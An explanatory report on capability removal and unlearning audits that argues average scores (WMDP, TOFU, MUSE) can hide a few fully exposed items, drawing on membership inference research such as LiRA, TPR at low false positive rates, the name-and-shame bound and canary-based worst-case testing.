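# Why average scores hide the worst cases in capability removal audits

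## What is a capability removal audit, and what does its score average over?

Capability removal is any attempt to make an AI model lack specified knowledge or skills. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from so much text that their developers cannot vet every fact in it, and some of those facts later cause problems. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, name privacy, copyright and safety as three kinds of problem. A model may repeat someone's personal details, reproduce a copyrighted book, or help a person who means harm. A capability removal audit tests whether the removal worked. The auditor questions the model about what it should not know and usually reports an aggregate score, one number that pools the results over many questions.

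The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that attackers can get around refusals with adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks"), but a model that lacks the harmful knowledge cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak works. The case for removing the knowledge is even stronger for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies.

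In an example from October 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the cuts seem to have slowed the growth of a skill more than they removed one. The 9.5-point difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro could mean that the released model now fails at one class of attack every time, or that it has become a little less reliable at all of them. The two percentages are consistent with both explanations, and anyone defending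 a network would want to know which is true.

### Unlearning and filtering

Developers have two main routes to removal. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned specified data or knowledge. Its vocabulary comes from deletion requests, in which people ask a developer to remove their records from a model's training data. The records whose influence should be removed are the forget set, and the rest of the data is the retain set. The surest way to remove that influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This new model is the retrained baseline, and unlearning tries to produce a model indistinguishable from it with less computation. For large language models, the baseline is mostly an ideal. Qiu and colleagues observe that the training data are too large for anyone to retrain on request, and that outside auditors often have no access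 to them.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an unlearning method that Li and colleagues built to remove hazardous knowledge, trains the model a little further on hazardous and harmless text at once. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations of one internal layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them abnormally large, so the later layers have trouble processing them. On harmless text, a penalty keeps the activations close to their original values.

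Training data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their filter keeps any training document that contains fewer than two of those terms and sends the rest to a classifier, which keeps or removes them based on their content. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

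Auditing a filtered model therefore requires the opposite comparison from auditing unlearning. The filtered model was already trained without the forget set, or at least without the part the filter caught, so the auditor needs the unfiltered model to measure the filter's effect. Moonshot's 90.5% comes from this kind of comparison. Such figures have been rare. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

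*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a hybrid method that steers unwanted knowledge into designated parameters during training, then deletes those parameters. The paper evaluates the method using loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and acknowledges that loss may not prove that a dangerous capability is gone.

### Three common benchmarks

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, names TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as the field's most cited and used benchmarks. The survey by Qiu and colleagues supports this, listing 31 papers that use TOFU, 17 that use WMDP and 10 that use MUSE.

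WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for dangerous knowledge with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It is a proxy because Li and colleagues did not want to publish a manual for attackers, so their experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. The model's answer to each question is the letter from A to D that it rates most probable, and its score is the share of correct answers. Random guessing scores about 25%. RMU reduced the score of the model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues infer from a low score that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious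 use, but this inference depends on how many questions a low-scoring model could still know the answers to.

WMDP has no retrained baseline. Researchers apply it to off-the-shelf models, and Dorna and colleagues note that it doesn't define a forget set of training documents. In place of the score of a model that never learned the material, researchers use the 25% expected from guessing.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this difficulty by using invented knowledge. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a ready-made model on the pairs, so the researchers know that its knowledge of these authors came from that training. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives these sizes as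 40, 200 and 400 questions. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so it is also practical to produce the baseline, which is the same ready-made model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

The main score in TOFU, "forget quality", takes some unpacking. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester computes a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several false answers ÷ probability of a reworded true answer

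The probabilities are corrected for the length of the answer. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth. The tester compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the baseline using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value, called the forget quality, is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, so a high value is a good result for the developer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

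*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), short for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, uses real text, with BBC news articles published after August 2023 in one half of the benchmark and the Harry Potter novels in the other. In the news half, the forget and retain sets are separate random groups of articles. In the books half, the forget set is the novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki, because a model that has unlearned the novels is still allowed to know about them. Two of the six criteria concern what the model can still output. For verbatim memory, the tester gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. For knowledge, the tester asks questions about the text and compares the answers with the correct ones. Both comparisons use ROUGE, a measure of how much wording two texts share, and both scores are plain averages over the forget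 set.

### What one number pools

Audit scores most obviously pool over items, where an item is one fact, question or task that the audit tests. WMDP accuracy and the two MUSE scores are averages over questions. Forget quality in TOFU is a p-value, not an average, but it also pools items, so two fully remembered facts out of 400 barely affect it. Changing two answers can move the largest gap between the distributions by at most 0.005, and with 400 questions in each collection, the gap must reach about 0.096 before the p-value falls below 0.05.

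Maini and colleagues guard against this danger when they check that an unlearned model remains useful. They compute nine scores (three measures on each of three sets of questions that the model should still answer) and combine them with a harmonic mean so that a low score does not get averaged out. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08. However, each of the nine scores is already an average over questions. The forget side of the benchmark has no such protection, though a single failure there could expose somebody.

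A score can also average over repeated attempts, because a chatbot normally picks its words with some randomness and may answer the same question differently each time. The standard WMDP procedure takes only the single most probable letter. For the ROUGE scores in TOFU, Maini and colleagues likewise use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next word. Both methods therefore test only one of the answers the model might give. Researchers who do repeat a test tend to average the results. O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their prompt-based attacks three times and plotted the mean with its standard deviation. Averaging is sensible for comparing defences, but an attacker who tries three times keeps the best result.

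Finally, a published score may also average over several training runs. Unlearning involves random choices, such as the direction in which RMU pushes the activations, so the same recipe produces a somewhat different model each time. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) plots its TOFU results as an average over three runs. If two runs remove the model's knowledge of an author and the third doesn't, the average matches none of the three models, including whichever one the developer releases.

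One reason audits use pooled scores is that comparing models on each example separately is expensive. Maini and colleagues considered a procedure from a 2023 unlearning competition that does this, but rejected it because the guidelines called for more than 500 copies of the model, and training that many large language models would cost too much.

A hypothetical example shows how two models with the same average score can differ. An auditor tests both on 100 dangerous items. Model A answers each item correctly in 2% of attempts. Model B answers two items correctly every time and never answers the other 98 correctly.

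| | Success rate on items 1 and 2 | Success rate on items 3 to 100 | Average over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 2% |

An auditor who asks each question once should expect two correct answers from either model and would report the same score for both. But in model B the removal failed completely for two items, so anyone who asks for one of them gets it on the first try. No item in model A is that exposed, at least to someone who asks only once. More questions of the same kind would make the average more precise, but the auditor would still have to look at individual items to tell the models apart.

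### Membership inference, and the thesis

Privacy researchers ran into this problem before anyone audited language models for dangerous knowledge. Their standard test is the membership inference attack, an attempt to guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version works because models usually predict text they were trained on better than other text. The attacker measures the model's loss on the record and, if the loss is below some threshold, flags the record as a member of the training data.

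Two rates describe how well the attack does. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. With invented counts:

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The TPR is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, and the FPR is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The attack is correct on 54.5% of all 2,000 examples, hardly better than chance, but 100 of the 110 examples it flags are members.

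A looser threshold raises both rates and a stricter one lowers both. MUSE's privacy criterion combines all the thresholds by using the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. An attack that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Lee and colleagues measure the difference between the unlearned model's AUC and the retrained baseline's, as a fraction of the baseline's AUC. Only one of the eight unlearning methods they tried avoided severe leakage by this measure. But a method could pass with a few examples completely exposed, for the same reason that model B passes with its two items.

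This report tests the claim that when a removal matters for safety, auditors must judge it item by item and in the tail, meaning the few items with the worst results. The arithmetic above shows that an average can hide such items, but not that they are dangerous. One exposed medical record harms the patient whatever happens to the other records, whereas building a weapon takes many steps, and Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high WMDP score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence. How much harm two surviving facts out of a hundred could do depends on what the facts are and what else an attacker needs.

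## Why did privacy researchers stop trusting average attack accuracy?

Many early papers on membership inference graded an attack by how often it guessed right. In the test, someone trains a model and tosses a coin. On heads the attacker gets an example from the training data, on tails a fresh example from the same source, and must say which it is. The share of right answers is the attack's balanced accuracy, and random guessing scores 50%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that this number is unfit for judging privacy, and the debate over averages largely starts from that paper.

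Privacy researchers objected that accuracy gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, although they rarely matter equally to an attacker. Someone who wants to prove that a particular patient was in a hospital's training data loses little by overlooking other patients, but every false claim makes the true ones less believable. They also objected that accuracy is averaged over everyone, so it can hide privacy breaches that affect particular people.

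### Two attacks with equal accuracy

To make the second complaint vivid, Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A gets the answer right every time for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. The accuracy of attack A is 0.1% × 1 + 99.9% × 0.5, which also comes to 50.05%. Yet among 100,000 users, attack A settles the membership of 100 people beyond doubt, while attack B yields a hunch about each person that is hardly better than a coin toss. (The letters run the other way from the two hypothetical models in the previous section, where model B had the concentrated failures.)

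Both attacks are invented, so the experiment that comes with them matters more.

### A loss threshold on real images

Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They took the usual precautions against overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, and the classifier got 92% of new pictures right. The simplest attack, the loss threshold, had a balanced accuracy of 60% against this classifier, which looks like a real leak.

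They next examined the attack's most confident guesses. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, only 48% were members, which is slightly worse than random guessing. Of the 1% with the highest losses, all were non-members. The attack was good at showing that a picture had *not* been in the training data, but that is rarely the privacy concern. When the researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, it flagged no members (a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%).

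A classifier has a low loss on an easy picture, such as a typical photograph of a truck, whether or not it trained on that picture. The lowest losses therefore include many easy pictures from both inside and outside the training data, and a single loss threshold cannot separate them from the pictures the model memorised. A high loss is more informative. It suggests that the model did not train on the picture, because models usually fit even the hard examples in their training data.

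### Why the area under the curve hides the problem

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR. As the threshold loosens, the curve rises from the bottom left corner, where the attack flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. Random guessing gives the diagonal line between those corners. The loss attack on CIFAR-10 did no better than the diagonal below an FPR of 20%, so its respectable accuracy came from thresholds at which it also flagged many non-members.

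The AUC, the area under this curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Its weakness is that it gives equal weight to equal stretches of the horizontal axis. Carlini and colleagues point out that FPRs above 50% account for more than half of the loss attack's AUC, though nobody could use an attack that wrongly flags half of all non-members. FPRs below 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the axis, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Carlini and colleagues put the AUC of attack A at about 51%, but their own numbers give about 50.1%, which is even closer to the 50% expected from random guessing.

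They therefore recommend plotting both axes on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold step the same length. A horizontal axis from 0.001% to 100% has five such steps, two of them below 0.1%. When a single number is needed, they suggest the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

How low the rate should be is a real choice, as attacks A and B show. These values follow from their definitions:

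| | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50.05% | 0.2% | 0.101% |
| Attack B | 50.05% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, attack A finds only twice as many members as attack B, because half of the members A finds are lucky guesses. At 0.001%, A finds about a hundred times as many as B. Testing at a low false positive rate reveals a small group of exposed people only if the rate is low compared with the group's share of all members.

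### The likelihood ratio attack

Having found the fault, Carlini and colleagues built an attack to correct it. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, asks whether the model's loss on a picture is low *for that picture*. To answer, the attacker needs to know how models behave when they have trained on the picture and when they haven't, and learns this from shadow models:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models (256 for CIFAR-10) on random subsets of a pool of data, arranged so that half of the models train on the target example and half do not. The same models serve for every other example in the pool.
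2. For each shadow model, the attacker records *p*, the probability it gives to the example's correct label.
3. The attacker converts each probability to φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian.
4. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from the "in" models, which trained on the example, and another to those from the "out" models, which did not. This takes only four numbers, a mean and a variance for each group.
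5. The attacker queries the model under attack, computes its φ, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker flags the example as a member.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies the ratio test. Among all tests with a given FPR, the one that thresholds the ratio of the two likelihoods has the highest TPR. LiRA only approximates this optimal test because it compares one number per model instead of whole models and assumes that those numbers follow a Gaussian.

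Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 97% on each of two pictures (the figures are invented). Both pictures have φ = 3.48 and the same loss. Every Gaussian in this example has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Mean φ of "in" models | Mean φ of "out" models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard picture | 4.0 | 1.0 | about 19 |
| Easy picture | 4.2 | 4.0 | about 0.9 |

A loss threshold has to flag both pictures as training data or neither. Under LiRA, the model's answer on the hard picture is 19 times as likely if that picture was in the training data as if it wasn't, while its answer on the easy picture is slight evidence that the easy picture wasn't in the training data.

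An attacker could count how many "out" models score as high as the model under attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that with *N* shadow models, an attacker using this method can't aim for an FPR below 1/*N*, which is about 0.4% with 256 models. A fitted Gaussian extends beyond the observed values, so the attacker can aim for 0.1% or less, but must trust the curve's shape where there are few data. When the researchers added the parts of the attack one at a time, a separate threshold for each picture raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 0% to 1.7%, and the conversion to φ raised it to 1.9%. The Gaussian ratio test made the largest difference, raising it to 5.6%, and querying the model on mirrored and shifted copies of the picture raised it to 8.4%.

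### What the new measure did to the ranking of attacks

The team also reran older attacks under the same conditions. One, by Long and colleagues, picks out the 10% of examples that least resemble any other and makes confident guesses only about those. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of pictures with 100 classes.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
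|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA scores highest on both measures, so the case against averages rests on the other two rows. On CIFAR-100 the loss threshold is far more accurate on average than the outlier attack (78.0% to 54.5%), but it can't confidently identify anyone. A developer who had tested a model with both attacks and compared their accuracies would have worried about the wrong attack.

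LiRA's lead was smaller on text. Against a small GPT-2 language model, its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 1.4%, compared with 1.1% for the best older attack on that measure. Most removal audits concern language models, so the image results are a poor guide to how much LiRA would find in those audits.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether unusual examples are more exposed than others. They added 1,000 unusual pictures to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the distance between the "in" and "out" values for each picture. For ordinary pictures, the distance was mostly close to zero. Pictures from a slightly different source were easier to detect, and deliberately mislabelled pictures were much easier. The researchers also found pairs of models in which one was 100 times as vulnerable as the other, although both had the same gap between training and test accuracy, a common warning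 sign of overfitting. A model that generalises well on average may therefore still have highly exposed examples.

Such a test takes a lot of compute. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) needed about seven minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model and about 29 hours to train 256. Training that many large language models is impractical, though researchers have since adapted LiRA to unlearning on a smaller scale.

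### How far the new measure has spread

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticize the use of the true positive rate (TPR) at an extremely low false positive rate (FPR), but even they describe it as a recent consensus. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, make it their primary standard for audits, in which the tester knows who the members are. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, compare it with accuracy, precision and AUC and choose TPR at 0.1% FPR.

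Newer experiments have reproduced the original finding with other attacks. In *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026), two attacks on a CIFAR-10 model both have an AUC of about 0.81, but at an FPR of 0.01% one identifies 2.76% of members and the other 0.11%, a 25-fold difference. Jebreel and Sánchez found a reversal when they compared a loss threshold with the "offline" version of LiRA, which needs less compute and uses only "out" models. The threshold had the higher AUC, 60.0% against 55.6%, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found only 0.1% of members, no better than chance, while offline LiRA found 3.3%.

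Some recent papers still report average scores. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports AUC and accuracy alongside TPR at 1% FPR, and *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC and TPR at 1% FPR. A 1% FPR is ten times as lenient as the 0.1% that most of the papers above use and a thousand times as lenient as Carlini and colleagues' strictest setting, so a "low" FPR can mean quite different rates in different papers.

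Testers are sometimes lenient because their test set is too small to measure very low false positive rates (FPRs). The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting the true positive rate at FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, alongside AUC, when the test set is large enough for a reliable estimate. A tester with 400 non-members, as many as there are questions in TOFU's largest forget set, can't measure an FPR of 0.1%, because a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.25%.

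Chen and colleagues point out that some testers fear a miss more than a false alarm. A copyright owner who searches a model's training data for stolen works wants to find all of them and can check the doubtful cases afterwards. For such testers, Chen and colleagues reverse the usual measure. They fix the share of members that the test misses at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and count how many non-members it still clears. An auditor of dangerous knowledge seems closer to the copyright owner than to the attacker in a privacy breach, since a false alarm only requires a second look, while a missed item could do much more harm. If so, the auditor should examine one extreme of the curve, as privacy researchers do, but might need the opposite extreme.

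### The objection from rarity

Even at a low FPR, the chance that a flagged person's record really was in the training data depends on how common members are among the people the attacker tests. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) had already considered cases in which only a small fraction of the candidates are members, and proposed a measure based on precision, the share of flags that are correct. In 2026, Jebreel and colleagues criticized the new consensus on the same grounds, arguing that testing at a low FPR overlooks how rare members usually are.

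If *s* is the share of members among the candidates, then

precision = *s* × TPR ÷ (*s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR)

Take an attack with a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, and let it loose on 100,000 candidates:

| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 40 | 99 | 29% |

The attack is the same in every row. Flagging a candidate multiplies the odds that it is a member by TPR ÷ FPR, which is 40 here. If half the candidates are members, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 40 to 1. If 1% are members, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 40 to 99, so most flags are wrong.

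These figures are close to published ones. On a dataset of shopping records, LiRA had a TPR of 4.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, and Jebreel and colleagues calculate that its precision falls from 97.6% to 82% when the share of members falls from half to a tenth. They asked that an attack keep a precision of at least 95% with 10% members, and 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset in their review passed. (In some of the other cases, the published numbers did not allow a verdict.)

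Jebreel and Sánchez measured the effect on CIFAR-10, with LiRA aiming for an FPR of 0.1%. They also varied how carefully the developer had trained the model under attack:

| Training of the model | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| More precautions against overfitting | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
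| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

The table shows the effect of rarity across each row. Down the rows, it shows that better training makes LiRA less effective, with the TPR falling from 10.2% in the top row to 2.8% and then 0.6%. Rahmani and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which brought LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR down to 0.18%, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. These results weaken the claim that LiRA threatens well-trained models, but they don't restore confidence in accuracy or AUC, which the same experiments show to be misleading.

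The objection weakens the low-FPR measure less than it first appears to. Carlini and colleagues chose TPR and FPR over precision because neither rate depends on the share of members, which testers often don't know. Anyone who does know the share can work out the precision from the two rates, as in the table above, but not from an AUC. The share also varies from case to case and is not always small. It is one half in an example from *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), where an attacker knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies, on two different conditions, but not which one.

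A stricter FPR also raises precision. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, LiRA had a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 2,200, and even with 1% members the precision would be about 96%. But an FPR that low is hard for an outside attacker to hit, because they have to choose the threshold from shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the models with more precautions against overfitting, the precision at 1% members averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 35 points. LiRA also flags partly different examples each time someone retrains the models.

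An auditor who knows which records were in the training data avoids much of this problem. They can set the threshold on the model itself and don't need a flag to identify the members. They are counting how many members an attacker could single out, so the relevant number is the TPR at a low FPR. Jebreel and colleagues are right that a person flagged with 29% precision can still plausibly deny being in the training data, though they allow that the flag may give an attacker a lead. The flag has raised the probability of membership from 1% to 29%.

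Rarity matters again when the auditor does not know in advance which few items survived a removal and has to search for them. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 items survive, and the auditor's test has the same error rates as the attack above. The test would find 40 of the surviving items, miss the other 960, and raise 99 false alarms.

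## Why can a test at a low false positive rate still miss one exposed record?

Testing at a low false positive rate keeps an attack's lucky guesses from hiding its confident ones, but the true positive rate is still a share of all members. If an attacker can identify one person with certainty and nobody else, that person counts as only one out of thousands of members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, therefore criticised the new measure on much the same grounds as the old ones. They argue that a person whose record leaks does not care whether the model also leaks 0.1% or 10% of the other records. They want privacy tests to report the risk to the most exposed individual.

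### Name and shame

One counterexample is a mock defence called "name and shame". Its designer picks one target record in advance. The training algorithm outputs 1 if that record is in its data and 0 if it isn't, and ignores everything else. The result is useless as a model, but it is a clean test case for a privacy measure because it fully reveals one person's membership and reveals nothing about anyone else's.

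Suppose an auditor tests it on a dataset *D* with |*D*| records, after a coin toss for each record has decided whether it goes into the training data. Pick one of the records at random. With probability 1/|*D*| it is the target, and the best attack is always right about the target. Otherwise the output carries no information about the record, so the attack flags it with some probability *q*, whether or not it is a member. This gives

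TPR = 1/|*D*| + (1 − 1/|*D*|) × *q*

FPR = (1 − 1/|*D*|) × *q*

and so TPR = FPR + 1/|*D*|. An attack that makes worse use of the output has a lower TPR, which is why Aerni and colleagues state the result as a bound, TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|*D*|. At an FPR of 0.1%, where random guessing has a TPR of 0.1%, the bound works out as follows:

| Records in the test | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
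| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.102% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1001% |

If a defence leaves one record exposed, a developer can make the defence look as private as they like by testing it on more records that it does protect. The exposed record becomes a smaller share of the average score, but is no safer.

Using an even stricter FPR helps little. With 50,000 records, half of them members, the attack would identify one of the 25,000 members with no false alarms. Most readers would take the resulting TPR of 0.004% as a sign that the defence works.

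### Twenty thousand models

Nobody would deploy name and shame, so Aerni and colleagues checked whether ordinary models also concentrate their leaks in a few examples. They used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They set 64 aside as shadow models for LiRA, attacked the other 19,936, and summarised the resulting scores in two ways.

The usual population figure used one threshold for each attacked model, set from that model's scores on all 50,000 pictures so that the attack wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the pictures the model had not trained on. The average true positive rate was about 4%. The individual figures used one threshold for each picture, set from that picture's scores across all the attacked models, about half of which had trained on it. At that threshold, the attack wrongly flagged the picture in at most 0.1% of the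 models that had not trained on it.

| Pictures | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | about 4% |
| The 500 most exposed | 63% |
| The single most exposed | 99.9% |

The 4% is the share of members that an attacker can confidently pick out of one model's training data. The 99.9% is the chance that an attacker picks out one particular picture, given that the model trained on it. A hospital that wants to know how many patients a breach could affect might reasonably ask for the first number, but any one patient would ask for the second. (The single threshold has a further fault, since an FPR of 0.1% over all pictures can be much higher for some of them.)

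The middle row shows how steeply exposure falls. It pools the 500 most exposed pictures, only 1% of the dataset, yet the pooled risk is more than a third lower than the risk to the most exposed picture.

### Canaries as stand-ins for the worst example

To measure an FPR of 0.1%, an auditor needs well over 1,000 trials in which the example was absent from the training data. A trial is one example tested on one model, so an auditor can collect trials by training many models or by testing many examples on each model. Training many models is expensive, and few auditors can train 20,000. Testing many examples on each model normally gives a population average.

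Aerni and colleagues' compromise is to use canaries, examples that an auditor inserts into the training data to stand in for the most exposed real ones. They replaced 500 of the CIFAR-10 pictures with canaries and trained 64 models, with each canary in exactly half of them and the other 49,500 pictures in all of them. They then used each model in turn as the target and the other 63 as shadow models, which gave 500 × 64 = 32,000 trials. The canary was absent from the target's training data in 16,000 of these trials, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms, enough for a usable estimate.

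The result is still an average, now over canaries, so it reflects the worst case only if every canary is about as exposed as the worst real example. If the canaries were 500 random pictures, the TPR would be close to the population's 4%. A test with 500 deliberately mislabelled pictures produced a curve of TPR against FPR close to that of the single most exposed picture, and it took 64 models instead of 20,000.

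The most exposed real pictures suggested using wrongly labelled pictures as canaries. They included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. A model trained on the picture of people labelled "truck" may well answer "truck" for it, while a model trained without that picture is unlikely to. Training on one canary must also not help the model learn the others. If an auditor inserted 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would leave less of a trace. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they contain no pattern to learn.

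Aerni and colleagues say that their measure catches name and shame, and it does if the auditor tests the target itself. The canary version, which needs less computation, would miss it. If the target is one of 500 canaries, the same formula gives a TPR of at most 0.1% + 1/500 = 0.3%, and if the target is not among them, the attack does no better than chance. Canaries can reveal a weakness shared by a whole class of records if the auditor has thought of that class, but not a lone record exposed for a reason nobody anticipated.

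### What five defences leaked

The researchers then tested five defences that lack a mathematical guarantee. One of them, self-supervised learning, has two variants, SimCLR and MoCo. For comparison, they included an undefended model and DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), a training method that limits how much any one example can change the model at each step and then adds random noise. The population figures below come from standard LiRA, and the canary figures come from the best attack and canaries they devised for each defence.

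| Defence | Accuracy on new pictures | Population TPR at 0.1% FPR | Canary TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
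| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) has the lowest population figure of the five defences but the second-highest canary figure. In this method, a teacher model learns from the private pictures, a generator produces synthetic ones, and a student model learns only from the teacher's answers to the synthetic pictures. An attacker who queries the student can identify 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries, although some earlier papers argued that the method protects privacy because the synthetic pictures don't look like the private ones.

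Some of the increases in the table come from stronger attacks. HAMP randomises the confidence the model reports, which LiRA relies on. The researchers therefore used an attack that checks only whether the model correctly classifies 18 mirrored and shifted copies of the picture. This almost tripled the population TPR before they used any canaries. For the self-supervised models, they attacked the inner network that does most of the learning, which requires more access than an ordinary user has. But for RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, they used LiRA in both columns, so the whole increase comes from the canaries.

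An auditor can also pass a bad defence by choosing the wrong canaries. Self-supervised models do most of their learning without labels, so a wrong label has no effect on that part of training. For these models, the researchers used out-of-distribution canaries, which were pictures from a different dataset (ImageNet), each from a different class.

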